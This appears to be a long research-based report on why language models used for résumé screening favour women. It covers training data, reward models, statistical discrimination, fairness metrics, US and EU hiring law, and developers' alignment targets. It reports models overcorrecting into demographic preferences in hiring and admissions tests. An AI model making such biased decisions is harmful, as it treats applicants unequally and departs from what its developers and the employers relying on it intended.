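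Research on another kind of bias suggests how both could happen. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* examines cues that sway a model's answer, such as a user suggesting a wrong one. Four of the five base models changed their answers only 0.2 to 4 per cent as often as their post-trained versions. The base models already contained a trace of the relevant internal direction, but post-training made it three to five times stronger and made it control the answer. Post-training could similarly cause a weak preference for women from pretraining to affect hiring decisions. Testing this would require changing the gender direction inside matched base and post-trained models and observing their hiring decisions.

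### The safety data

Of the model families Wang and colleagues studied, only OLMo 3 has fully open training data, so they searched that data for a cause. The supervised fine-tuning set contains 2,152,112 examples, of which 110,295 concern safety, such as refusing harmful requests. They used language models to classify each safety example at three levels: whether it mentions a group, whether it deals with how people perceive or treat the group, and whether it argues for the group's equal standing. Human checks agreed with the classifications at least 97 per cent of the time.

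Gender came up in 5.8 per cent of the safety examples, race in 5.1 per cent and disability in 4.6 per cent. The gap between gender and disability widened at the stricter levels, where examples about the treatment of disabled people were 22 per cent rarer than those about gender, and examples arguing for their equality were 34 per cent rarer. Wang and colleagues think this imbalance partly explains why post-training helps women and Black candidates but not disabled ones.

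The counts are suggestive at best, because they compare only three groups and three points can line up by chance. The published percentages imply that race was more common than gender at the two stricter levels, yet across the 20 post-trained models the advantage for women was larger than the advantage for Black candidates. The internal shifts in OLMo 3 do follow the order of the counts (race, then gender, then disability), but Bone and colleagues measured a flat gender effect in the same model family, which makes it less clear what there is to explain.

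About 6,400 safety examples mention gender. They make up 0.3 per cent of the fine-tuning set, which could still be enough to change the model's behaviour. A direct test, which counting examples can't replace, is to remove them, repeat the fine-tuning and run the hiring experiment again.

### Preferences and rewards

The later stages of post-training could also tilt a model if the people or programs that judge its responses prefer answers that favour women. There is little evidence of a uniform preference among reward models, which often do this judging. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* reports that, on Winogender, six reward models scored sentences with male pronouns higher, four scored those with female pronouns higher, and six showed no significant difference. Skywork-8B scored the female version higher in about 27 per cent of pairs, and Eurus-RM-7B did so in about 65 per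 cent. The paper concludes that such preferences mostly depend on the individual training run.

The reward models' scores were much more consistent on the stereotypes in StereoSet. Twelve of the same 16 scored the stereotypical sentence higher for gender, twelve did so for occupations, and none scored the opposite sentence significantly higher in either category. If this tendency carried over into hiring, it would strengthen the occupation pattern but would not produce an advantage for women in every job.

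In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026), a reward model gave the same response a higher score under a prompt with a male attribute than under the female version 73.8 per cent of the time. This bias need not carry over to the model being trained. GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning, compares several responses to one prompt and rewards those that score above the average for that prompt, so adding a constant to every score under male prompts does not affect the comparison. Training does pick up the reward model's bonus for responses written for the prompt being scored, which encourages the model to answer the male and female versions differently.

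Biased judgements can cause a gap when they reach the model. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) trained reward models with different architectures on open preference datasets and found gender bias in all of them, which suggests that the datasets are the source. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) introduced the bias deliberately. The model had to recommend one of two occupations to a person, one mostly female and one mostly male. They flipped a growing share of the preference labels that went against the stereotype, trained reward models on the result, and used these to select responses for fine-tuning.

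With ordinary reward models, more bias in the labels led to more stereotypical job recommendations from the fine-tuned models. The effect spread to film recommendations, which were not part of the training. With a reward made up of separately scored criteria, none of which tracked the gender a response favoured, the recommendations hardly changed. The experiment shows that biased preference data can produce a gender gap, even on subjects the data doesn't cover. It doesn't show that real preference data made commercial models favour women, because the planted bias was towards stereotypes and was much more deliberate than anything known to be in those models' data.

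Separating the effect of post-training data from that of the base model requires changing one while keeping the other fixed. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) does this for 32 cognitive biases. It fine-tunes each of two base models on its own instruction data and, separately, on the other's, which gives four combinations. If the biases come from the instruction data, models that share that data should show similar biases, and if they come from pretraining, models that share a base should. Bone and colleagues summarise the result as pretraining mattering most, with instruction tuning playing a secondary role. Applying a hiring test to models fine-tuned in this way would show whether the advantage for women comes from the base model or the post-training data.

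## Inference about candidates from their gender

Pretraining and post-training may explain where a model's preference for women came from, but not how it affects the model's decisions. The model could add the same small bonus to every woman's application. Or it could treat gender as evidence about something the CV leaves out, such as the candidate's ability. Economists draw a similar distinction for human employers.

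### Tastes, averages and mistaken beliefs

In Gary Becker's 1957 theory of taste-based discrimination, employers dislike hiring from a group and act as though its members cost more than their wages. In the theory of statistical discrimination, which Edmund Phelps and Kenneth Arrow developed in the early 1970s, employers have no such dislike. They can't observe how productive an applicant will be, so they estimate it from what is known about the applicant's group. Arrow added that these expectations can be self-fulfilling, for instance if people whom employers expect to be unproductive see little point in training.

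A standard version of the statistical theory combines the two sources of information:

*estimate = (1 − r) × group average + r × CV score*

Here *r* is the reliability of the CV, from 0 (worthless) to 1 (perfect). An employer can hold different beliefs about two groups' averages or about how reliable their CVs are, and the effects differ:

| Belief about the group | Estimate for a CV scored 70 | Estimate for a CV scored 30 |
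|---|---|---|
| Average 50, reliability 0.6 | 62 | 38 |
| Average 55, reliability 0.6 | 64 | 40 |
| Average 50, reliability 0.8 | 66 | 34 |

A higher average helps every member of the group equally. Higher reliability helps those with strong CVs and hurts those with weak ones.

Economists have usually assumed that employers' beliefs about groups are correct. *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (Bohren, Haggag and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the discrimination research in ten journals from 1990 to 2018 and found that fewer than 7 per cent of papers allowed for mistaken beliefs. Employers may be mistaken because they rely on a stereotype or because they lack information. For example, an employer could be right about women and men in general but not know that only unusually strong women apply for a certain job. *The cyclicality of hiring discrimination* (Lippens, 2025) adds that beliefs can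 go out of date, as when more educated women enter the labour market.

A language model pays no wages and gains nothing from a good hire, so "taste" can only mean a bonus or penalty that doesn't depend on predicted performance. "Belief" is shorthand for decisions that vary as they would if the model were estimating performance.

### The same CV after a higher barrier

Suppose Claire and David both apply for a job, and both CVs say "senior engineer". At their old company, ability was spread evenly from 0 to 100 among both women and men. The company promoted men to senior engineer if their ability was above 60, and women if theirs was above 70. The promoted men therefore had an average ability of 80, and the promoted women 85. An evaluator who knows the two thresholds and nothing else about the candidates should expect Claire's ability to be 5 points higher than David's.

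This inference depends on four premises:

1. Women faced the higher barrier in this field at the time. Barriers change, and in some occupations men face them.
2. The barrier selected for ability. If the company had instead denied women training, Claire might be less skilled than David. If it had turned women away at random, there would be fewer senior women, but they would be no better than the men.
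3. The CV leaves ability uncertain. If it also included a very reliable test score, the job title would add little.
4. The same ability matters in the new job, and women can use it there. Claire's advantage might not show up in her sales figures if the new firm's clients prefer to deal with men.

The evaluator must also know the size of the barrier. If the women's threshold was 62, promoted women average 81, and an evaluator who assumes it was 70 overrates them by 4 points.

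If models made this inference well, women's advantage should be largest in male-dominated occupations, where women have usually faced more resistance. Wang and colleagues did not find this pattern in post-trained models. If anything, the models' preference for women was slightly stronger in female-dominated jobs. The increase in women's advantage with pay fits the inference better, if women had to overcome greater barriers to reach well-paid jobs.

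### Credential premiums in models

Wang and colleagues tested whether the same qualification counts for more when a woman has it. They added terms to their equation that let each qualification's weight differ by group. The table gives the results, in log odds, for the 20 post-trained models. The weights for men are for White men without a disability.

| Qualification | Weight for men | Extra weight for women | Increase |
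|---|---|---|---|
| General skills (per standard deviation) | 0.192 | 0.129 | 67% |
| Work experience (per year) | 0.513 | 0.021 | 4% |
| Education (per year) | 0.115 | 0.006 | 5% |
| Grades (per standard deviation) | 0.469 | 0.009 | not significant |
| Technology skills (present or absent) | 0.467 | −0.001 | not significant |

The premium is large for general skills and small or absent for everything else. Once the equation includes these terms, the estimated separate bonus for being a woman is close to zero (−0.008, with a standard error of 0.038). That estimate is for a candidate with no years of education or experience, and nobody in the experiment was close to that, so it doesn't establish that women's whole advantage comes from how the models treat their credentials.

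The premium for experience may also partly reflect differences between occupations. When a woman competes with a man, the extra term equals her own years of experience, not the difference between the candidates' years. Its coefficient will therefore be positive if models favour women more in occupations where everyone has long experience, even if they reward an extra year equally for women and men. Estimating the premium within each occupation would separate these two explanations.

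Much of the skills premium was already present before post-training. In the matched pairs of models, the premium rose from 0.031 to 0.112 with post-training, but the weight on men's skills rose faster, from 0.036 to 0.171. The premium therefore fell from 86 to 66 per cent of that weight. The premium for experience was close to zero before post-training and 0.023 after it.

Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, found a similar kind of difference in a separate recruitment test. Discrimination against minority groups was minimal on average, but the weight given to signals of productivity varied by demographic group.

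### The penalty for missing experience

Some of the invented candidates had no work experience. Their résumés left out the whole work section, including the descriptions of their general skills, so the models had much less information about them. Wang and colleagues estimated that the penalty for having no experience was 0.040 larger for women than for men (standard error 0.015).

The penalty reduces women's advantage without reversing it. When both candidates have experience, the coefficient for being a woman is 0.136, so the models choose the woman about 15 per cent more often. When neither has experience, the coefficient is 0.136 − 0.040 = 0.096, or about 10 per cent more often. The penalty every candidate receives for missing experience is also dozens of times larger than this extra penalty for women. *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (2026)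 also suggests that women who lack a credential are not necessarily rated below men who lack it.

In the matched pairs, the penalty rose from 0.002 before post-training to 0.069 after. But the base-model estimate is so imprecise that the increase could be part of a general strengthening of all the models' responses. The penalty also has a smaller effect than the premiums. Wang and colleagues calculate that post-training added 0.140 to the log odds of a woman with average qualifications through the premiums and subtracted only 0.014 through the penalty, averaged over all candidates.

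### Whether these are beliefs

Together, the two results are evidence against the simplest statistical account, in which a model treats women as better on average. An evaluator with that belief should rely on it most when the CV contains little information, so women's advantage should have grown when the work section was missing, but it shrank. The pattern looks more like the last row of the earlier table, where the evaluator treats one group's CVs as more reliable. If that group is women, they gain more from strong evidence and lose more when it is missing.

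Another possible explanation is that post-training data contains many examples that praise accomplished women, and a model may learn from them to respond warmly to such women without estimating anyone's ability. The premium for general skills was about the same for women (0.129), Black candidates (0.118) and disabled candidates (0.138). The thought experiment would predict this because all three groups have faced barriers, but a habit of praising successful people from disadvantaged groups would also produce it.

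Bohren and colleagues prove more generally that any gap in decisions about otherwise identical candidates is compatible with a range of combinations of preference and belief, so matched résumés alone can't identify its source. Wang and colleagues go further than most audits by measuring how the gap changes with the evidence. They describe the behaviour as consistent with statistical discrimination and leave open whether the inferences are accurate.

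### Human employers as a benchmark

Human employers also seem to favour women slightly on average. In the meta-analysis *The State of Hiring Discrimination* (Lippens, Vermeiren and Baert, 2021), women received positive responses at 1.04 times the rate of men, which is the 4 per cent advantage mentioned earlier. Its 169 studies cover ten grounds of discrimination, including ethnicity, age and appearance, and only 62 of their 306 experiments compare women with men.

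The figure depends somewhat on the method:

| Estimate | Ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 62 experiments | 1.05 | 0.98 to 1.12 |
| Without outliers | 1.07 | 1.02 to 1.11 |
| Adjusted for publication bias | 1.04 | 1.01 to 1.07 |

Lippens and colleagues also estimate that a new experiment could plausibly find a ratio from 0.65 to 1.69, so the average is a poor guide to any one employer or job. Galos and Coppock estimate from 57 studies that women have an average advantage of 1.2 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.4.

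Studies disagree about the trend. In the data that Lippens and colleagues pooled, women had a 14 per cent advantage in experiments that ended between 2002 and 2010 and none in later ones, though the difference between the periods is not significant without the outliers. *On the trajectory of discrimination* (2023), which covers 361,645 applications over 44 years, finds instead that women's position improved. Employers favoured men in male-dominated and mixed occupations until about 2009, after which the gap closed or slightly reversed. Discrimination against men in female-dominated jobs stayed stable throughout. IZA World of Labor's *Hiring discrimination across vulnerable groups* supports the second account and notes that changes in study design do not explain the shift. In both accounts, recent employers are close to neutral on average.

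The 13 per cent advantage in post-trained models is about three times the 4 per cent advantage in the human data (a ratio of 1.04). These models therefore enlarge a small human preference on gender but reverse a large one on race. Human employers gave Black applicants 32 per cent fewer positive responses, whereas the models chose them 8 per cent more often.

The factor of three is partly due to the format, because the models had to choose between two people and the employers mostly did not. In the yes-or-no test by Gao and colleagues, the median gap was 0.63 percentage points. At an approval rate of 50 per cent, that is a ratio of about 1.01, which is below the human figure. I am therefore not confident that models favour women more than employers do when the models assess applicants one at a time.

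### What would test the inference

The models' preference for women was worth just under three months (0.23 years) of work experience. If that preference is an accurate inference, women should outperform men with the same CV by the amount that this extra experience improves performance.

Testing that prediction requires data on many real people in real jobs. If a year of experience raises performance by 0.1 standard deviations, the predicted gap is 0.023 standard deviations, and a study would need about 30,000 women and 30,000 men to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. The employer would also have to hire without regard to gender. If it demanded more of women, the women it hired would perform better because of that selection, and the data would appear to support the model.

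Fictitious résumés can't supply this evidence because nobody goes on to do the job. Wang and colleagues drew each candidate's qualifications first and attached a gender afterwards, so no invented woman had overcome anything to get her record. That is what makes the comparison clean, and it is also why the comparison can't reveal whether the same inference would be right about real applicants. (Whether an accurate inference would be fair is a separate matter, which the next section takes up.)

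Performance data can still mislead without a measure of employers' beliefs. In a study by Bohren and colleagues, participants acting as employers made wage offers to 20 workers based on profiles that included gender and nationality but no results from the task. Women received lower offers and performed less well, but the gap in offers was much smaller than the gap in performance. A researcher using the usual analysis would conclude that the employers were prejudiced against men. But when asked what they expected, the employers underestimated the performance gap, and these mistaken beliefs explained a large part of the result.

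The researchers then told the employers how each group had actually performed, and the employers' next ten offers shifted toward what that information supported. An auditor could run the same test on a language model with invented résumés. If a statement about women's and men's average performance in a job changes the gap, the model's decisions depend at least partly on something like a belief. The statement might instead simply prompt the model to be neutral, so the auditor should vary it, sometimes reporting that women perform better and sometimes that men do. A gap that follows the reported difference in both directions would be hard to explain as a fixed bonus for women.

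## Which kinds of fairness a gap violates

Even if models are right that women tend to outperform men with the same CV, an individual man could still object. In the earlier example, the women promoted to senior engineer had an average ability of 85 and the men 80, but David's ability might be 95 and Claire's 71. Whether it is unfair to prefer Claire depends on the standard of fairness, and a screening tool usually can't meet every standard at once.

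### Four standards and the case for correction

The name-swap standard requires a model to give the same answer when only the applicant's gender changes. It protects applicants as individuals. If David would have got the interview as Claire, he can complain, however well other men did. The standard also doesn't require agreement about who is qualified. But it covers only what the swap changes, so a model can meet it and still penalise women through other details. Wilson and Caliskan recall Amazon's 2018 disclosure that its recruiting tool had marked down graduates of all-women's colleges.

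The standard of equal selection rates compares the share of women who get through with the share of men, whatever the cause, so it would expose a tool like Amazon's. Burrows (2026) defends the legal version of this check in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, arguing that the legal question is whether a screen measures what the job requires. Burrows formerly chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces discrimination law at work. However, if female and male applicants for a job differ in their qualifications, equal selection rates can mean rejecting stronger candidates of one gender in favour of weaker candidates of the other.

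Equal error rates allow for such differences. This standard requires that qualified women and men have the same chance of selection, and that unqualified women and men do too. The gap between female and male surgeons in the biography experiment violated this standard. The standard is attractive for hiring because it ties fairness to merit, but an employer can rarely check whether it is met. The employer never sees how rejected applicants would have performed, and managers' ratings of the people hired may be biased.

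If fairness means matching workforce statistics, a shortlist for an occupation that is 10 per cent female should be about 10 per cent female. This standard is a sensible check on a model that writes stories about typical workers, because it shows whether the model exaggerates a real imbalance. As a hiring target, it would preserve the current gender balance, including any effects of past discrimination.

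Some people would accept an advantage for women as a correction. One argument is that if women faced higher barriers, their CVs understate their ability. Another is that an occupation that shut women out should now make room for them, even if their CVs are accurate. But this disadvantages individual men who excluded nobody. An advantage that comes from a language model is also a poorly targeted correction. Post-trained models favour women even in occupations where women are the majority, and no employer chose the size of the advantage or decided when it should end.

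### A conflict in an occupation that is 10 per cent female

Suppose 200 women and 800 men apply for 400 interviews in an occupation that is 10 per cent female. Women make up a larger share of the applicants than of the workforce because more women have recently trained for the job. Of the applicants, 100 women and 300 men are qualified. The table compares three possible shortlists.

| Shortlist | Women | Men | Women's selection rate | Men's selection rate | Qualified women rejected | Qualified men rejected |
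|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All qualified applicants | 100 | 300 | 50% | 37.5% | 0% | 0% |
| No career breaks | 80 | 320 | 40% | 40% | 20% | 5% |
| Workforce share | 40 | 360 | 20% | 45% | 60% | 0% |

The list of all qualified applicants passes the name-swap test and contains no errors, but men and women are selected at different rates. Women make up 25 per cent of the list rather than 10 per cent.

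The "no career breaks" list comes from a tool that ignores gender and rejects anyone who has taken time out of work. This removes 20 qualified women and 15 qualified men, and 35 unqualified men take their places. The tool passes a name-swap test and selects women and men at exactly equal rates, so an auditor who checked only those two things would approve it, even though it rejects qualified women four times as often as qualified men.

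The "workforce share" list matches the statistics but fails the other three standards. The tool has to use gender and reject 60 qualified women to produce it.

The conflict between equal error rates and equal selection rates is a matter of arithmetic. Let *q* be the share of a group that is qualified, *t* the chance that the tool selects a qualified person and *f* the chance that it selects an unqualified one. The group's selection rate is

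*q × t + (1 − q) × f*

If *t* and *f* are the same for women and men, the difference between their selection rates is

*(q for women − q for men) × (t − f)*

For the list of all qualified applicants, the difference is (0.5 − 0.375) × (1 − 0) = 12.5 points. It disappears only if women and men are equally likely to be qualified, or if the tool selects qualified and unqualified people at the same rate.

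A corrective advantage is easiest to defend as a tie-break. With only 300 interviews, a lottery among the 400 qualified applicants would give women 75 places on average, while a tie-break in their favour would give them 100. Everyone interviewed would still be qualified, but a third of the qualified men would miss out instead of a quarter.

### The four-fifths guideline and forced choices

US regulators have a rule of thumb for unequal selection rates. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, define its impact ratio as a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. Under the EEOC's guidance, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact if the difference is also statistically significant, with a *z* of at least 1.96:

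*z = difference in rates / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))*

Here *p* is the overall selection rate, and *n₁* and *n₂* are the numbers of applicants in the two groups. If an employer selects 40 per cent of women and 30 per cent of men, the ratio is 0.75. With 50 applicants of each gender, *z* is only 1.0, so the difference could easily be due to chance. With 500 of each, *z* is 3.3.

The 22 models in Rozado's main experiment chose the woman 56.9 per cent of the time and the man 43.1 per cent:

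*43.1 / 56.9 = 0.76*

That ratio is below 0.8, so by this measure the models had an adverse impact on men. But the guideline is meant for real applicants to a particular job, and a forced choice between near-equals exaggerates the disparity. Every extra selection for a woman is one fewer for a man, so the ratio drops below 0.8 once women win more than 55.6 per cent of the choices. In a real applicant pool, qualifications would settle many comparisons. If they settled half, and women and men won equally often in that half, women's overall share would fall to 53.5 per cent and the ratio would rise to 0.87.

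A forced choice also can't record a tie. The next table shows how much this matters, using the yes-or-no results from Gao and colleagues. The ratio of callback rates is the kind the guideline uses. The last column uses only the discordant pairs, which is closer to forcing the model to prefer one of the two candidates. Both ratios divide the lower figure by the higher one. The callback rates are approximate because the published averages are rounded.

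| Model | Women's callback rate | Men's callback rate | Ratio of callback rates | Ratio in discordant pairs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 65.3% | 64.7% | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 57.9% | 56.1% | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 90.0% | 92.0% | 0.98 | 0.47 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 27.9% | 22.1% | 0.79 | 0.29 |

GLM-5.1 gave the man and the woman different answers in only 2,739 of 48,048 pairs. Among those, the man got a yes in 1,208 and the woman in 1,531. That ratio of 0.79 looks like adverse impact because it is below the 0.8 threshold, but the callback rates across all pairs are almost identical. Claude 3 Haiku is the only one of the 13 models whose ratio of callback rates is below 0.8.

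The guideline can also miss large gaps in rejection rates when a tool accepts nearly everyone. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted 92 per cent of men, so the ratio would fall below 0.8 only if the model accepted fewer than 74 per cent of women. It would then be rejecting women more than three times as often as men.

### How small gaps accumulate

The median gap in those yes-or-no tests was 0.63 percentage points. If a woman and a man each sent 100 applications, a gap of that size would make a difference of less than one interview on average. Over a million applications from each gender, the difference would be 6,300 interviews. Gaps also compound when a hiring process has several stages. If men pass each of five stages at 95 per cent of women's rate, they receive offers at 77 per cent of women's rate (0.95⁵), which is below the four-fifths threshold even though each stage is well above it.

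When many employers use the same model, its errors may also fall repeatedly on the same people. If ten employers decide independently, a candidate whom one wrongly rejects has nine other chances. But if all ten send the same CV to the same model with similar instructions, the other nine may well reject the candidate too.

Bommasani and colleagues found this kind of repetition in real hiring data. They studied about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, all screened by one vendor, pymetrics, whose software scored people on online games rather than CVs. Of the applicants who applied for ten positions, 4 per cent got a negative recommendation every time, more than independent decisions would produce. In a simulation, applicants needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected for every position below 0.1 per cent, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.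 The researchers ran the same analysis on the 83,000 fictitious applications that Kline and colleagues had sent to large companies, but those outcomes were consistent with independent decisions.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) objects that if the numbers of jobs and candidates are fixed, the same number of people end up without work whether or not employers share a model. Rejection by one firm also changes the pool of candidates left for the others. Sharing a model therefore affects who goes without a job more than how many do. For gender, the main concern is who goes without, and using a variety of models might not help much, because most newer chat models lean towards women. An employer who switched from one to another would often keep the same tilt.

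### Human reviewers

Employers often have a person make the final decision, but that person may never see the applications an algorithm rejects. Bommasani and colleagues treat a negative recommendation from pymetrics as a rejection, because a position received 2,404 applications on average, too many for anyone to read. Reviewers have more influence when there are fewer applicants. Bommasani and colleagues cite earlier research in which candidates whom an algorithm ranked in the bottom half still reached the shortlist 18 to 31 per cent of the time.

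Such overrides could shrink the gap even if reviewers didn't notice it. As a rough illustration, suppose reviewers accept everyone Claude 3 Haiku recommends and 25 per cent of the people it rejects, regardless of gender. Women's rate would rise from 27.9 to 45.9 per cent and men's from 22.1 to 41.6. The gap would shrink by about a quarter, from 5.8 points to 4.3, and the ratio of men's rate to women's would rise from 0.79 to 0.91.

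Human reviewers may defer to a model's biased judgement or add biases of their own. Wilson and Caliskan warn of automation bias, the tendency to see a computer's judgement as objective and to trust it over conflicting human judgements. This tendency is a general finding about people and automated advice, and there is much less evidence on how recruiters respond to advice that slightly favours women. Recruiters would have trouble detecting this preference because they see each CV under only one name, and the written explanations that Karvonen and Marks examined never mentioned gender.

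### US discrimination law

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans sex discrimination in employment and protects men as well as women. It supports two kinds of claim. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of sex, which is close to the name-swap standard. Disparate impact means using a neutral-looking practice that disproportionately harms one group. A disparate impact claim starts from unequal selection rates, but an employer can defend the practice by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity.

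An accurate generalisation about women and men is not a defence to disparate treatment. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that an employer could not charge women larger pension contributions on the grounds that women live longer on average. By the same reasoning, an employer who deliberately preferred Claire because promoted women tend to be more able would risk liability even if the statistics were right. Intent is harder to establish when the preference comes from a model and the employer doesn't know about it, but easy when the employer has told the model to favour women, as some do in the hope of removing bias.

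In a June 2026 opinion, the Justice Department declared the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact unconstitutional, saying they pressured employers to discriminate by race. The opinion does not amend Title VII or end private and state-law claims, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). The EEOC's enforcement plan now prioritizes disparate treatment, according to AGG's *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC’s Rescission*.

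The four-fifths rule may also soon lose its official backing. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which were never binding law because the EEOC can issue binding Title VII regulations only on procedure, record-keeping and reporting. In its agenda, the EEOC projected a final decision in November 2026 to rescind the guidelines' interpretive parts, effective January 2027. The National Law Review reported that no final rule had been issued yet and that the change would not bind other agencies that use the guidelines. Courts and auditors could still use the ratio as evidence.

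Employers also have less legal room to give a corrective advantage. Guidelines from 1979 described when an employer could voluntarily take sex into account, for example after an analysis found an actual or potential adverse impact. The EEOC rescinded them in June 2026, and employers can no longer cite good-faith reliance on them as a defense, as Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026) explains. The EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, said Title VII protects all American workers equally (HR Dive, 2026). A model's built-in preference for women would have been hard to defend even under the old guidelines, because no employer's analysis led to it.

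### The Workday case

The main test of these rules for AI is *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California against Workday, whose recruitment software is used by more than 11,500 organisations. Derek Mobley sued in 2023, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. The sex discrimination claims came after a request in November 2025 to add them, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. These claims allege harm to women, whereas most chat models in hiring tests favour women.

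The court has let disparate-impact claims proceed but rejected the claim that Workday intended its tools to discriminate, as Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports. The court also held that Workday could be liable as an "agent" of employers, because employers had plausibly delegated rejecting and advancing candidates to it. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) adds that the court did not accept that Workday was an employment agency. In June 2026 the judge also allowed claims under California law to continue, reasoning that Workday can be directly liable for what its tools do on an employer's behalf.

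In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked to proceed as a class, and Workday opposed the request on 10 November. Its arguments bear on both accumulation and human review. Workday says that employers make the decisions, that each employer switches on and configures the features itself, and that applicants reported the same results from the 112 employers that used a challenged feature as from nearly 500 that did not. Bot Mutiny's summary of the filings, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), stresses that these are Workday's claims, not findings. The hearing is on 9 March 2027, so no court has yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

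### New York City, Illinois and the European Union

New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, requires employers who use automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit and publish impact ratios by race and gender. It does not require them to fix the tool, even if a ratio is as low as 0.5. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, and Gaebler and colleagues cite a count of only 19 published audits in the first six months. Wilson and Caliskan criticise an exemption for firms that use the tools alongside human decision-makers, because the human may simply follow the tool. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

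Illinois regulates the outcome of employers' AI use. Since January 2026, an amendment to its Human Rights Act, Public Act 103-0804, has barred employers from using AI in recruitment, hiring or promotion in a way that has the effect of discriminating on grounds such as sex. It also requires employers to notify people that they are using AI, but it does not require an audit or set a numerical threshold.

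The EU's AI Act classes recruitment systems as high-risk, which brings duties such as conformity assessment and continuing monitoring. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). During the delay, Directive 2006/54/EC still bans direct and indirect sex discrimination at work.

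All these laws protect women and men alike, at least on paper. They differ in whether an average over many jobs could hide an occupation pattern:

| Law | Could an average hide an occupation pattern? |
|---|---|
| Title VII, disparate treatment | No, because a single rejected applicant can bring a claim |
| Title VII, disparate impact | Not if the check is done job by job, as the US guidelines provide |
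| New York City's Local Law 144 | Yes, because the city's guidance does not address the difference between pooled and job-level ratios |
| Illinois Human Rights Act | Possibly, because the amendment prescribes no calculation |
| EU AI Act | Possibly, depending on how developers and employers test |

In the pymetrics data, averaging across positions obscured disparities within individual positions. The pooled recommendation rate was 52.5 per cent for Black applicants and 58.3 per cent for White applicants, a ratio of 0.90. When Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, they found an adverse impact on Black applicants in 10.6 per cent of positions.

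Even a job-by-job check can miss a gap like women's 4.8-point disadvantage in the most male-dominated occupations of the PNAS study. A gap of that size puts the ratio of women's pass rate to men's below 0.8 only if fewer than 24 per cent of men pass (4.8 / 0.2 = 24). The gap is also hard to show as statistically significant, because few women apply. If 20 per cent of men pass and a tenth of the applicants are women, an employer would need about 2,900 applicants for one job for a 4.8-point gap to reach a *z* of 1.96.

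## When a gap counts as a failure of alignment

Discrimination law is mostly about how a tool treats applicants. Alignment, in the sense used here, also depends on whether the people responsible for the model intended that treatment. An illegal gap is not a failure of alignment if the developer intended it, and an unintended gap can be one even if it is too small for a court to notice.

"Alignment made models favour women" can mean any of three things, and each needs its own evidence.

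| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Post-training caused the gap | The same test on a base model and its post-trained version, or retraining without the suspected data |
| Developers intended the gap | Instructions to the people who rate responses, reward rules, or a statement from the developer |
| The gap departs from what developers intended | A stated norm that covers the task, and a test precise enough to show that the model breaks it |

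Suppose a model recommends women 3 percentage points more often than men with the same résumés. If its base model had the same gap, post-training didn't cause it, but a developer who wanted equal treatment has still failed to get it. If the developer deliberately trained the model to favour women, post-training caused the gap and the model is doing what its developer wanted, though an employer who wanted equal treatment would still call it misaligned. Swapping the names on the résumés gives the same result in both cases, so it can't establish what the developer intended.

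### Why "unbiased" needs a target

A gender gap can be called a failure of alignment only once someone has chosen a target for the model. Researchers at Anthropic showed this early on in *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Ganguli and colleagues, 2023). They had models choose pronouns for Winogender sentences and measured how closely the probability of a female pronoun followed women's share of each occupation in US labour statistics. A correlation of 1 means that the pronouns track the workforce figures, and 0 means that the two are unrelated.

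Ganguli and colleagues could change the instructions to push their larger models either towards matching an occupation's actual share of women or towards using "she" about half the time. For an occupation that is 10 per cent female, the first target implies "she" in about 10 sentences out of 100, and the second implies about 50. Either could arguably be called unbiased, and the researchers did not declare either one right for every use.

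Anthropic's researchers also asked models whether to admit students to a law course, changing only the student's race. When told not to discriminate, the largest models could overcorrect and favour Black students, especially after more post-training. The researchers had seen this by early 2023, before most of the hiring experiments on gender.

Hiring decisions seem harder to steer than pronouns, since instructions to be neutral rarely removed the hiring gap in later experiments. This is possibly because an instruction about pronouns names the word the model has to choose, while a slight preference for women in hiring is visible only across many résumés, and the model is usually given one or two.

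### The targets developers have chosen

The clearest published target is in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025), which describes how the company's models should behave. Under the spec, a model that helps someone make a decision must not show a preference based on protected traits, unless the law or the context requires it. In OpenAI's example, if a proof by a student called Mike scores 5 out of 5, the same proof by Maria must also score 5, and a score of 4.5 is a violation. The rule has "root" authority, the highest level in the document, so employers and users cannot switch it off.

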